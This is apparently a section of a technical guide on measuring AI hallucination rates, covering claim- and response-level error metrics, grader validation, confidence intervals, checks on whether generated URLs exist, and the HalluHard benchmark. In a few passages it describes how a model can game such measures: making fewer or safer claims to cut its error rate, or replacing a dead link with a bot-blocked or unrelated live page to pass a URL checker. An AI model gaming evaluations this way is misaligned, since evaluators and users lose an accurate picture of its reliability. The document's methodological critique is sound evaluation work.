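If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a response of 5 claims has about a 5% chance of containing an error, and a response of 20 claims has about an 18% chance. In practice errors tend to cluster, because a model that confuses two people will get several details wrong at once. For the same claim-level error rate, clustering means that fewer responses contain an error.

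OpenAI published both rates for GPT-5 in August 2025, using real ChatGPT traffic with search on. GPT-5 consisted of a fast model, gpt-5-main, which replaced GPT-4o, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, which replaced o3. These are OpenAI's figures:

| | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with a minor or major error | 12.9% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Responses with at least one major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 4.8% |
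| Correct claims per response | 6.8 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

For gpt-5-thinking, the two rates are almost the same only by coincidence, since they are defined differently. The model made 7.2 correct claims per response and 4.5% of its claims were wrong, which works out to roughly one wrong claim for every three responses. Only 4.8% of responses count as bad because the response-level rate ignores minor errors and because some responses contain several errors. A reader who saw only the 4.8% figure could wrongly assume that the other 95.2% of responses had no mistakes.

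The number of correct claims matters because a model can lower its error rate by making fewer claims. Suppose an answer has eight safe claims, all correct, and two risky ones, one of which is wrong. The claim-level error rate is 10%. If the model leaves out both risky claims, the rate falls to zero, but the reader loses a true detail as well as a false one. Adding ten obvious truths to the original answer also lowers the claim-level rate, to 5%, without removing the error.

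GPT-5's fast model made fewer claims per response than GPT-4o, about 6.5 against 7.8. If each claim had remained equally likely to contain a major error, and errors were independent, making fewer claims would have lowered the share of responses with a major error from 20.6% to about 17.6%. The actual figure was 11.6%, so most of the improvement must have another cause.

Different tests of the same model can also give different values for both rates. aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows*, a news summary of a later OpenAI card, gives GPT-5 Thinking an error in 1.1% of claims and a major error in 7.3% of responses. Compared with the August 2025 figures, the claim-level rate is about a quarter as high, while the response-level rate is about 50% higher. A second-hand summary is weak evidence for the exact numbers, but the pattern is possible, since longer answers made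 up of claims less likely to be wrong would produce it.

OpenAI's 2026 figures come from harder prompts, so they can't be compared directly with the 2025 figures. In the August update, GPT-5.6 Sol had an error rate roughly 60% below that of GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets of prompts. The absolute error rates can't be worked out from this reduction alone, because a 60% drop could be from 20% to 8% or from 1% to 0.4%.

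OpenAI measured hallucination in GPT-6 Astra, released in September, using only conversations that users had flagged. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two measures: the share of responses with any error and the share that repeat the error the user had reported. The second is narrower, because a model could avoid the reported error and still make a new one. OpenAI found Astra substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at the settings with the least reasoning.

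Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the launch post gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 12.2%. Both rates come from the same test, so they are the useful comparison, and they suggest that errors fell by about two thirds. Comparing Astra's 4.2% with the 4.8% for GPT-5 would wrongly suggest that little had changed in a year. OpenAI has since replaced Astra with a newer version, which its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers.

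### Checking the automatic grader

People can grade a few hundred answers by hand, but not the many thousands of claims in tests like these, so most testers use a language model as the grader. For part of its GPT-5 testing, OpenAI first had o3 list all the factual claims in a response that were relevant to the prompt. It then gave o3 the claims in batches of ten to look up on the web and mark as true, false or unsure. The grader may miss a claim, split one claim into three or rely on an inaccurate web page. The tester also has to decide whether "unsure" counts as an error.

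The grader, o3, was also one of the models under test, and a grader may miss mistakes that it would make itself. Web access reduces this problem but probably doesn't eliminate it. The bias would have favored o3, yet gpt-5-thinking still made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 did.

To validate a grader, a tester compares its verdicts with those of people who have not seen the grader's verdicts. OpenAI did this for the grader it used on ChatGPT traffic and found that human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of claims. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers had. This is plausible, since a program can look up every date. But the inspection is less convincing if the people doing it knew which verdicts came from the grader, and OpenAI does not specify whether they did.

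The 75% agreement is also hard to interpret by itself. If 5% of claims are wrong, a grader that marks every claim as true will agree with perfect human labels 95% of the time. So how good an agreement figure is depends on how many of the sampled claims are wrong. If OpenAI checked a random sample of claims, the grader and the reviewers disagreed on 25% of them, more than five times the 4.5% that gpt-5-thinking got wrong. If the sample contained mostly suspected errors, 75% may be quite good.

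Two separate numbers are more informative than overall agreement. One is the grader's sensitivity, s, the share of real errors that it catches. The other is its false alarm rate, f, the share of true claims that it marks as wrong. If the real error rate is p, the grader will report:

reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives a correction:

p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a grader catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 3% of true claims. A reported rate of 12.7%, as for o3, would correspond to a real rate of about 12.6%, because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel. But a reported 4.5%, as for gpt-5-thinking, would correspond to a real rate of about 1.9%, and a model that made no errors would appear to hallucinate 3% of the time. These grader rates are invented for illustration, but they show that false alarms matter more as models improve, and that the ratio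 between two models' reported rates can be wrong even when the same grader judges both.

A sound validation would draw claims from every model in the comparison, include enough real errors to estimate s, and have at least two people label each claim independently. How often they agree roughly indicates how clear the task is. If two experts agree on only 80% of claims, a grader shouldn't be expected to reach 95%. The validation must be repeated when the grader model or its instructions change, since either can shift both s and f.

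### Benchmarks of faithfulness to a document

AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA test factuality without giving the model anything to read. Testing a system that answers from supplied documents requires a measure of faithfulness to those documents. One of the best known is Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, which launched in December 2024 and had a second version a year later. Each task combines a long document with a request, such as a summary or an explanation, and an instruction to rely on the document alone. Language models first judge whether the response addresses the request, and then whether the document supports everything in it.

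The first check counters the incentive to make fewer claims. A vague two-line reply to a request for a detailed summary might contain nothing unsupported, but it fails because it doesn't fulfil the request. The second check fails the whole response if it contains even one unsupported claim. This is much stricter than a claim-level rate, so a score of 80% does not mean that 20% of the claims are unsupported.

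Two earlier examples show how FACTS Grounding differs from AA-Omniscience. The 1797 date in the answer about Jane Austen is true but unsupported, so it would pass a factuality test and fail FACTS Grounding. The Jeddah answer would do the reverse. A model that ranks well on one benchmark may therefore not rank well on the other.

Newer tests apply the same idea to professional work. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which Artificial Analysis runs with material from the legal AI company Harvey, has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Three judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria, with a check against the source documents for hallucinations. A piece that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination receives no credit. The word "material" leaves room for judgment, but the rule probably comes close to how a law firm would treat a memo with an invented fact in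 it. (HalluHard, another recent benchmark, extends the check to sources that the model itself cites.)

### What a reported rate has to include

A rate from a sample is an estimate, and its uncertainty depends mainly on the number of questions. For a share p measured on N independent questions, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / N)

The formula works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, where the Wilson interval, a standard refinement, is better. The Wilson interval is 10% to 24% for model 1, which gave 16 wrong answers out of 100, and 17% to 33% for model 2, which gave 24. These intervals overlap a good deal, so 100 questions are too few to be confident that model 1 has the lower rate. With 1,000 questions and the same percentage of wrong answers, model 1's interval would shrink to 14% to 18%. Halving the width of an interval takes about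 four times as many questions.

The AA-Omniscience rate is less certain than the size of the test suggests, because its denominator includes only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. For model 1 this is 20 questions, and the interval around its 80% rate runs from 58% to 92%. The more questions a model answers correctly, the fewer are left to estimate its rate. A result of zero errors also needs an interval. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in N questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 / N, or 3% for 100 questions.

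All of this assumes that the N observations are independent. Claims from the same response are not independent, and neither are repeated runs of the same question, as in the 2023 baseline. Counting each of them separately makes the interval too narrow. The usual remedy is to resample whole questions, together with all their runs and claims, and see how much the rate varies.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows what happens when this information is missing. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that Astra's listed hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% within a few hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. Both had returned to their original values by the next day. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the surrounding software and the particular run. Variation of that size is large relative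 to a rate of 4.2%.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out to Forlini that the system card does not give the number of test items. With 500 independent items, the interval would be 2.8% to 6.3% for the 4.2% rate and 1.1% to 3.6% for the 2% rate, so the change could be little more than noise. With 5,000 items, the change would be much too large to be noise. Both models' results changed by a similar number of points, so a change in the grader or the test items seems a likely explanation, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

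A model's name is not precise enough either, because versions with the same name can score differently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares GPT-5 as of 15 August and 3 October 2025, and the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose from 49% to 52%. Reasoning effort can also change the score, so Artificial Analysis lists each reasoning setting of Claude Fable 5.2 separately.

A usable report can still be short. For model 1, on a larger test with the same percentages, it might read:

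> We asked the 1 December 2026 version of the model 1,000 short factual questions drawn at random from our users' queries. We asked each question once, with web search off and the default reasoning setting. The model answered 800 correctly and 160 wrongly, and abstained on 40. It gave wrong answers to 16% of all questions (95% interval 14% to 18%) and to 80% of those it did not answer correctly (74% to 85%). A language model graded the answers. On 300 answers that two human reviewers also graded, it marked as wrong 92% of the wrong answers and 1% of the correct ones.

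The three raw counts are the most valuable part, because a reader who prefers another formula can work out the rate from them.

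## Checking whether a generated URL exists

Web addresses are easier to check than claims, but real pages disappear over time (link rot). Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that a quarter of pages that existed at some point between 2013 and 2023 were gone by October 2023. The share was 38% for pages that existed in 2013 and 8% for pages from 2023. A dead link in a model's answer may therefore be a real address repeated from old training text.

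When a URL does not resolve, meaning it returns an error or no answer, a useful check has to determine whether it is stale or invented. A copy in a web archive shows that the page once existed, so the URL is stale. If there is no archived copy, the model probably invented the URL, but this isn't certain because archives have gaps.

### The procedure

1. Extract the URLs from each answer, and store them with the answer and the date.
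2. Remove duplicates, but keep a count of how often each URL occurred.
3. Request each URL with browser-like headers and a timeout of at least ten seconds. A HEAD request, which returns only the status information, is quickest. If the server rejects it, send a GET request for the page itself.
4. Follow redirects and record the final address.
5. Read the status code. Treat 200 (success) as resolving, 404 (not found) and 410 (gone) as non-resolving, and everything else as unknown for now.
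6. Retry the unknown URLs some hours later, slowly, and if possible in a real browser.
7. Look up the non-resolving URLs in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved pages. Class a URL as stale if it has a snapshot and as invented if it has none. If the lookup itself fails, class the URL as unknown.
8. Report the unknown URLs as a separate class, with their number.

It is best to do all this within a day or so of collecting the answers, because more links stop working each week.

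### Extraction errors

Extracting a URL from the end of a sentence can easily include the full stop or closing bracket that follows it, and the address then fails. Stripping every closing bracket breaks real addresses that end in one, including many on Wikipedia. Line breaks can also split an address.

Such faults can account for most of a reported error rate. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models did not lead to a source. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), traces most of that figure to the checking program. The program read the references from PDF files, where the space after an identifier was often missing, so it treated the next word as part of the identifier. Of 154 citations that it classed as broken links, 116 had extra text attached to the identifier and 33 had an identifier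 that was cut short.

None of the 939 citations behind the 17% was fabricated. When İlter repeated the audit from the papers' source files, it found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the first program had extracted nothing, so bad extraction had hidden real fabrications as well as producing false positives. The easiest safeguard is to compare a few dozen failed URLs with the original answers by eye before calculating any rate.

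Removing duplicate URLs saves requests, but it can inflate the share of bad URLs, as it may have done in the 2023 experiment, so it is better to calculate the rate over all occurrences. Tracking parameters, the codes that some services add to the end of a link, give one page several addresses, which makes duplicates harder to spot. They can also cause an archive lookup to miss a page that was saved only under its plain address, so it is safer to look up both forms.

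### Blocked programs and false successes

With a short timeout, a check can wrongly count slow pages as dead, which is one reason to distrust the two-second limit in the 2023 experiment. Blocking is a bigger problem, because many sites refuse automated requests with code 403 (forbidden), and others return 429 (too many requests) when a program sends requests too quickly.

The best evidence on what these responses mean comes from Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They used an automated browser to open 600 URLs that their checking tool could not classify.

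| First response | URLs | Live page | Blocked | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 403 | 383 | 15.9% | 83.8% | 0.3% |
| 429 | 110 | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Connection error | 65 | 21.5% | 30.8% | 47.7% |
| Other | 42 | 19.0% | 4.8% | 76.2% |
| All | 600 | 32.0% | 57.0% | 11.0% |

Rao and colleagues add the live and blocked pages together and conclude that 89% were not dead, which is more than the evidence shows. A blocked request shows that the site is running, but a publisher's bot barrier can look the same whether or not the article exists. The 403 responses came mostly from academic publishers, whose addresses a model might well invent, so "unknown" is a better label for them than "live". The 429 responses are easier to classify, since nearly all of those pages opened normally on a second attempt.

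A success code can be wrong too. Some servers return code 200 with a page that reads "not found" (a soft 404), and others redirect every missing address to the home page. An invented URL on such a site passes the check. A checker can detect this by requesting an address on the same site that certainly doesn't exist, such as the original with random letters added. If both requests lead to the same page, the 200 is not evidence that the original URL exists.

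Site owners can also make an invented address work. Law (2025), in *New Study*, an article for the search-marketing company Ahrefs, advises them to find invented addresses that attract visitors from chat assistants and consider redirecting those addresses to a relevant page. Once an owner does this, a later test will count the invented URL as good.

### Rates for ten systems with web search

The main study by Rao and colleagues used answers that other researchers had collected for DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. They analyzed ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all from 2025 or earlier. Two were deep research agents, which search the web many times and write a long report, and the other eight were models with ordinary web search.

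| System | URLs | Non-resolving | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
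| GPT-4o mini search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

These figures are the basis for the study's main result, that 3–13% of the URLs were invented and 5–18% did not resolve. Rao and colleagues write in their abstract that the ten systems produced 53,090 URLs, but the rows add up to 23,269. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems in the DRBench collection.

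In the row for OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of the 4,121 URLs (about 416) did not resolve. About 144 of these (3.5% of the total) had no archive snapshot and count as invented. The other 272 or so had a snapshot and count as stale. Without the archive lookup, a tester who counted every dead URL as invented would have reported almost three times as many inventions.

The lookup also changes how the two agents compare. Google's agent had less than twice OpenAI's rate of dead URLs, at 18.5% against 10.1%, but almost four times its rate of invented ones. The gap per report is wider still because Google's agent gave more URLs. It gave about 113 per question, of which 13.3%, or 15 in a typical report, were invented. OpenAI's gave about 41, of which one or two were invented.

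Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent URLs more often than models with ordinary search, based on pooled rates of 10.7% and 4.8%. This is weak evidence about agents as a class, because the data cover two agents and only one had a higher rate than ordinary search. That agent, Google's, supplied 73% of the agents' URLs and so dominates the pooled rate. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, below the average for ordinary search.

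The last column also shows zero for all four OpenAI models. Together they gave 1,421 URLs, of which about 109 were dead, and none of the 109 had a snapshot. Rao and colleagues infer that these models made up every dead URL they gave, which may be right. But more than 90% of the models' URLs resolved, and a set of mostly real addresses would normally include a few pages that had died. At the rate for Google's two models with ordinary search, there should have been about 13 stale URLs. The zeros could also come from a fault in the lookup, such as one caused by a tracking parameter at the end of every address.

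### Differences by field

To compare subjects, Rao and colleagues put questions from ExpertQA, which covers 32 fields, to three models with web search. The models produced 168,021 URLs, of which 8.2% did not resolve. The rate was 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also among the ten systems.

| Field | All three | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
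|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology | 11.4% | 11.3% | 10.2% | 11.7% |
| Healthcare and medicine | 10.8% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 7.1% |
| Psychology | 10.2% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| History | 8.3% | 6.8% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| Business | 5.4% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |

This table mainly shows how many search results were dead or unreachable in each subject, because the URLs in this part of the study came from the records of the search tools rather than from the text of the answers. That also explains how GPT-5.1 could average 46 URLs per question. The table doesn't rank subjects by how much models make up, and the study does not report a rate of invented URLs for these questions.

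Rao and colleagues suggest that medical pages disappear more often because guidelines change and health organizations rebuild their sites. That may be part of the reason, but Claude's rate in medicine was more than three times Gemini's, even though all three models received questions from the same collection. The choice of search engine, or how particular sites treated the checking program, seems to matter at least as much as the subject.

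### How handling rules move the rate

Reddit supplied 15,273 of GPT-5.1's 83,736 URLs, or 18.2%. It limits automated requests so strictly that many of these failed when the program checked them in bulk, although the ones that Rao and colleagues tried individually worked. They therefore counted all Reddit URLs as live. They also worked out what other rules would have given:

- With Reddit URLs counted as live, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's URLs did not resolve.
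- With Reddit URLs left out altogether, the rate was 10.4%.
- With Reddit URLs counted as dead, it was 26.7%.

The first figure is correct only if GPT-5.1's search tool never returned a bad Reddit address. The last is almost certainly far too high, but a simple program would report roughly that figure if Reddit refused all its requests. Leaving out the Reddit addresses and reporting how many there were requires the fewest assumptions.

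The rule for 403 responses matters about as much for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because 17.0% of its URLs returned that code. Rao and colleagues did not count these URLs as dead but kept them in the total, which gives the 9.4% rate above. Removing them from the total would raise the rate to 11.3%, and counting them as dead would raise it to 26.4%. Either Claude or GPT-5.1 can have the higher rate, depending on the choice of the two rules.

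### Are the invented rates lower bounds?

Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented URLs as conservative lower bounds. Some errors do lower the measured rates. Soft 404s make some invented URLs look real, and the decision not to count 403 responses leaves out others.

Other errors push the rates up. A real page that died before the archive saved it has no snapshot, so the procedure counts it as invented. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but mistakenly list it among their reasons for calling the rates lower bounds. For the ten systems, they also counted 429 responses, timeouts and failed connections as non-resolving. When they later tested a sample of the 429 responses in a browser, 99% led to live pages.

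The archive's gaps have been measured for some collections of real URLs. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) checked the 5.4 million addresses from the Pew study and found that 26% were dead, made up of 16% with a copy in the Wayback Machine and 10% without one.

Suppose the same ratio held for OpenAI's deep research agent. Its 272 stale URLs would then imply about 170 more real pages that had died without leaving a copy:

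272 × 10 / 16 = 170

But the agent had only 144 dead URLs without a copy, so link rot alone could explain all the URLs classed as invented. For Google's agent, the same calculation gives about 368 real pages among the 1,504 URLs classed as invented. Removing them would lower its rate of invented URLs from 13.3% to about 10%.

The ratio varies a lot between collections. In a general sample of about a million web pages, the Internet Archive had copies of only about half of the dead ones. Among links from *New York Times* articles published in 2013, it had copies of about 95%, though that sample came from pages already in the archive, which probably inflates the figure. If coverage was that good for OpenAI's agent, its invented rate would fall only from 3.5% to 3.2%. The calculation therefore shows that 3.5% is not a lower bound, but not that OpenAI's agent invented nothing, because pages that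 a search engine returns may be better archived than the average page. The high rate for Google's agent is more certain, since it would still be nearly 8% using the ratio from the general sample.

The Internet Archive's gaps in recent news may be growing. According to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril*, 23 major news sites and Reddit block the crawler that the archive commonly uses. *The Guardian* allows the crawler but keeps its articles out of the archive's API, which a checking program would query. An Internet Archive help page lists a May 2026 report that more than 340 local news outlets were limiting the archive's access. If a link to one of these sites is dead and the archive has no snapshot of it, that is weak evidence that the model invented the URL.

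İlter had also called the original 17% a lower bound because some unclassified citations were probably phantoms too, but withdraws that argument in the corrected version. Both studies considered the invented sources that a check might miss but gave too little weight to the real sources it might wrongly flag.

### A control group from search results

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) offers a way to measure the false alarms. The researchers collected 171,264 ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek conversations donated by 613 people, and could usually see whether each cited URL had appeared in the search results the model received.

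Their checking rules were stricter than those behind the ten-system table. They consulted the Wayback Machine only after a 404 or 410, and put timeouts, blocked requests and server errors in an unknown class. These were the results for ChatGPT:

| Origin of the cited URL | URLs | Resolving | Unknown | Stale | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the search results | 159,580 | 86.0% | 10.4% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
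| Not in the search results | 8,930 | 88.8% | 9.5% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The rate in the last column is only half as high in the second row as in the first. If the column measured invention, the second row's rate should be much higher, because the model may have produced those addresses itself. The 3,190 URLs classed as invented in the first row came from a search engine, so nearly all of them must be false alarms. Most were probably real pages that had disappeared without leaving a snapshot. Amani and colleagues nonetheless treat them as hallucinated citations and call their label a conservative lower bound.

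The first row also lets us estimate the archive's coverage. Among search results that returned a 404 or 410, 55% had no snapshot, which is close to the figure for the Internet Archive's general sample. This is some evidence that pages from search results are not unusually well archived.

The rate at which the check mistakes real URLs for invented ones also varies by search tool. When Amani and colleagues ran the same 1,000 prompts through the companies' APIs, the check wrongly flagged 1.8% of the search results cited by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.1% of those cited by Grok 4.3. A single correction for all systems would therefore be wrong for most of them.

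Across the four platforms, the rates of invented URLs were mostly between 0% and 2%, compared with 3–13% in the study by Rao and colleagues. Newer models may account for some of the difference, but the questions were also more ordinary and the rules stricter, so comparing the rates does not show how much models improved.

### A baseline from ordinary search

Testers who cannot see a model's search results can use an ordinary search engine's results as a control group. Law did this with 16 million URLs from Ahrefs' databases and found that 2.38% of the URLs cited by ChatGPT returned a 404, compared with 0.86% of those cited by Gemini and 0.84% of those in Google's top 20 results. The exact numbers call for some caution because Ahrefs sells search marketing tools and Law's article promotes one of them.

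Without the baseline, Gemini's 0.86% looks like a small but real problem with invented links. With it, there is almost nothing left to explain, since Google's ordinary results failed about as often. ChatGPT's excess over the baseline was about 1.5 percentage points. (These rates cover only addresses that Ahrefs had already recorded, and an invented address is less likely to be among them, so they probably understate invention.)

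An evaluator can build such a baseline by entering the test questions into a search engine, collecting about as many results as the model cited, and running both sets through the same program on the same day, including the archive lookup. The share of search results the program classes as invented estimates its false alarm rate. If this was 2% and the model's rate was 3.5%, only about 1.5 percentage points would be evidence of invention. The two sets should contain pages of similar age and from similar sites, because a model that recalls addresses from training may cite older pages than a search engine returns.

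### Letting models repair their own links

Rao and colleagues turned a simplified version of their check into *urlhealth*, a free Python library with a default timeout of ten seconds. It labels a URL live if the server returns a 200. If the server returns a 404, the library checks the Wayback Machine and labels the URL dead if there is a snapshot and likely hallucinated if there is none. It labels the URL unknown after any other response, including a 410, even though that code means the page is gone.

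In a repair experiment, three models answered 435 ExpertQA questions and could use the tool to check the URLs in a draft, replace the bad ones and check again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went through four rounds on average, GPT-5.1 two or three, and Gemini 2.5 Pro one or two. Rao and colleagues report very large improvements, but the after-repair rates in their text don't match the rates calculated from their detailed results.

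| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-resolving before repair | 4.9% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| Non-resolving after repair, as stated in the text | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Stale plus invented after repair, from the detailed results | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Unknown after repair | 20.2% | 10.3% | 19.7% |

The study concludes from the stated rates that repair cut non-resolving URLs by a factor of 6 to 79, to below 1% for every model. But the detailed results imply a factor of about 7 to 10, and GPT-5.1 stays above 2%. This is still a large improvement for such a simple tool.

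The unknown URLs create more doubt than this discrepancy. In the browser test, between 8.5% and 13.5% of each model's unknown URLs were dead. If that also held after repair, the total share of dead URLs would be about 2% for Claude and Gemini and between 4% and 5% for GPT-5.1. The true share could be higher, because a model can improve its score by replacing a 404 with an address on a site that blocks bots, even if the new page doesn't exist.

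In an early trial, the small model GPT-5 nano called the checker but kept proposing URLs that the checker had already flagged. After as many as 14 rounds, its final answers still contained 48 invented URLs, and 7.5% of its URLs were not live. The stronger models acted on the results, but the checker tested only whether an address worked, so a model could have passed by replacing a dead link with any live page, even one unrelated to the claim.

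## What a URL check cannot show

A URL check shows only that an address works or once worked. People who follow a citation usually want to know whether the page contains what the model attributes to it (content support) and whether the claim is true.

Suppose a tester collects 100 citations from a model's answers, each with a claim and a URL. A program checks the URLs, and 95 resolve. A person then reads the pages and finds that only 70 support their claims. The program has detected 5 of the 30 faulty citations, or 17%. The other 25 lead to working pages that don't support the claim, so a citation that passes the check still has a 26% chance of being faulty.

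The count can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose another model has ten dead links but 85 citations that support their claims. Its count of dead links is twice the first model's, even though it has half as many faults. A milder version of this appeared in Rao and colleagues' comparison of ten systems, where Google's deep research agent had the highest rate of invented URLs but also one of the top scores for quality on the same questions.

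A claim can be supported even when its link is dead. Suppose the archive has copies of three of the five dead pages, and the copies support what the model wrote. The example has so far counted those three claims as unsupported. Without them, there are 27 unsupported claims, and the check has found two of them and raised three false alarms. Even an invented URL can accompany a true claim, because a model may have learned a fact from hundreds of pages without retaining any of their addresses.

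A URL check counts only claims that have a URL. If the same answers contain another 60 factual claims with no link, the 95% figure covers 100 of 160 claims, and the model could improve it by linking only the safest ones. Testers should therefore also report the share of factual claims that had a citation, just as they should report coverage alongside a hallucination rate.

Content support doesn't show that a claim is true either. The travel brochure that gives Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia fully supports a false claim. Support is still better to measure than truth for most purposes, because a reader can check it by opening one page.

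### HalluHard

The benchmark *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) checks separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced it. This citation would pass an existence check, because the paper exists and the model gave its details correctly. But the paper requires that "reference answers should not change over time".

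The benchmark has 950 seed questions in four domains:

- 250 are about law. Most come from earlier research on legal AI tools, and a language model wrote 50 more from past California bar exams.
- 250 are about research papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers are well known, with more than 1,000 citations each, and half are niche, with between 5 and 30.
- 250 are about medical guidelines that were public before 2023.
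- 200 ask for help with programming in Python, Scala, R or Elixir.

The models had probably trained on the material, given its early dates. A second language model plays the user, reads the conversation and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Every question ends with an instruction to cite sources in the text, and that instruction alone tends to produce more invented sources.

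For the three domains other than programming, a program splits the answers into single claims with their references. A judge built on GPT-5-mini then searches for the cited work, downloads the full text, including PDFs, and picks out the passages closest to the claim. It checks separately whether the reference is correct and whether the content supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated. Earlier automatic judges often used only the short excerpts in search results, which may not include the relevant table or footnote.

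To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 questions from each of these domains and sampled five claims per answer, for up to 1,500 claims per model and domain. They argue that a fixed sample keeps models comparable. It does stop long answers from dominating the total, but a model that makes only safe claims would still get a lower hallucination rate. The extractor also keeps only claims that come with a reference, so HalluHard, like the URL check, misses claims without one.

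These are the hallucination rates for the two models tested both with and without web search:

| | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

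Search greatly reduced hallucination on research papers and medical guidelines. It had no measurable benefit for GPT-5.2 in law or for Claude in programming, where the small increases in hallucination rate could be chance. Averages across all rows mix two measures, because the programming row counts responses with at least one error while the other rows count claims. Excluding programming, search lowered the average hallucination rate from about 61% to 46% for GPT-5.2 and from about 71% to 31% for Claude.

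These numbers are far higher than the rates in most product announcements. A true statement that cites the wrong paper counts as a hallucination here, so the numbers do not mean that three quarters of what GPT-5.2 wrote about research was false. The questions are also deliberately hard, and both models date from 2025.

### Sound references, unsupported claims

Fan and colleagues published the two verdicts separately for the research questions. Dividing the number of reference failures by the total number of hallucinated claims gives the share of hallucinated claims that a perfect reference check would find.

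| | Reference fails | Content fails | Either fails | Found by checking references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 24% |

Web search cut reference failures by more than three quarters for both models. Content failures also fell, but by much less for GPT-5.2, so checking references went from finding about a third of its faults to finding about an eighth. With search on, roughly half of GPT-5.2's claims with a correct reference still lacked support in the cited work, compared with about a quarter of Claude's. The 5-in-30 example at the start of this section is therefore close to the results for real models, though it slightly overstates how well the check works for GPT-5.2.

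Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text explains this, because a paper's title appears in many reference lists while its detailed findings may appear only in the paper. The models in the test also could not open PDFs from their search results, and much research is available mainly as PDFs. A model may therefore find the right paper but be able to read only its abstract.

Some of the gap between the two models may come from their choice of sources. Claude cited encyclopedic pages much more often than GPT-5.2, which more often cited research papers. An encyclopedia page is easier for a model to read and for a judge to check, so Claude's lower rate doesn't necessarily mean it represents difficult papers more faithfully.

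A smaller experiment in the same study supports the explanation about training text. It used 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and some about real but obscure ones. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and make things up about the obscure ones. The researchers theorize that an obscure work leaves just enough traces in the training text to lead a model to guess. If that is right, a model will often pair a real title with made-up details, which an existence check would not catch.

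In the domains that required citations, the rates also rose during a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones, probably because the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues. Testing each question only once will miss this. In programming, the rate fell instead as the conversations moved from "build X" to fixing a particular function.

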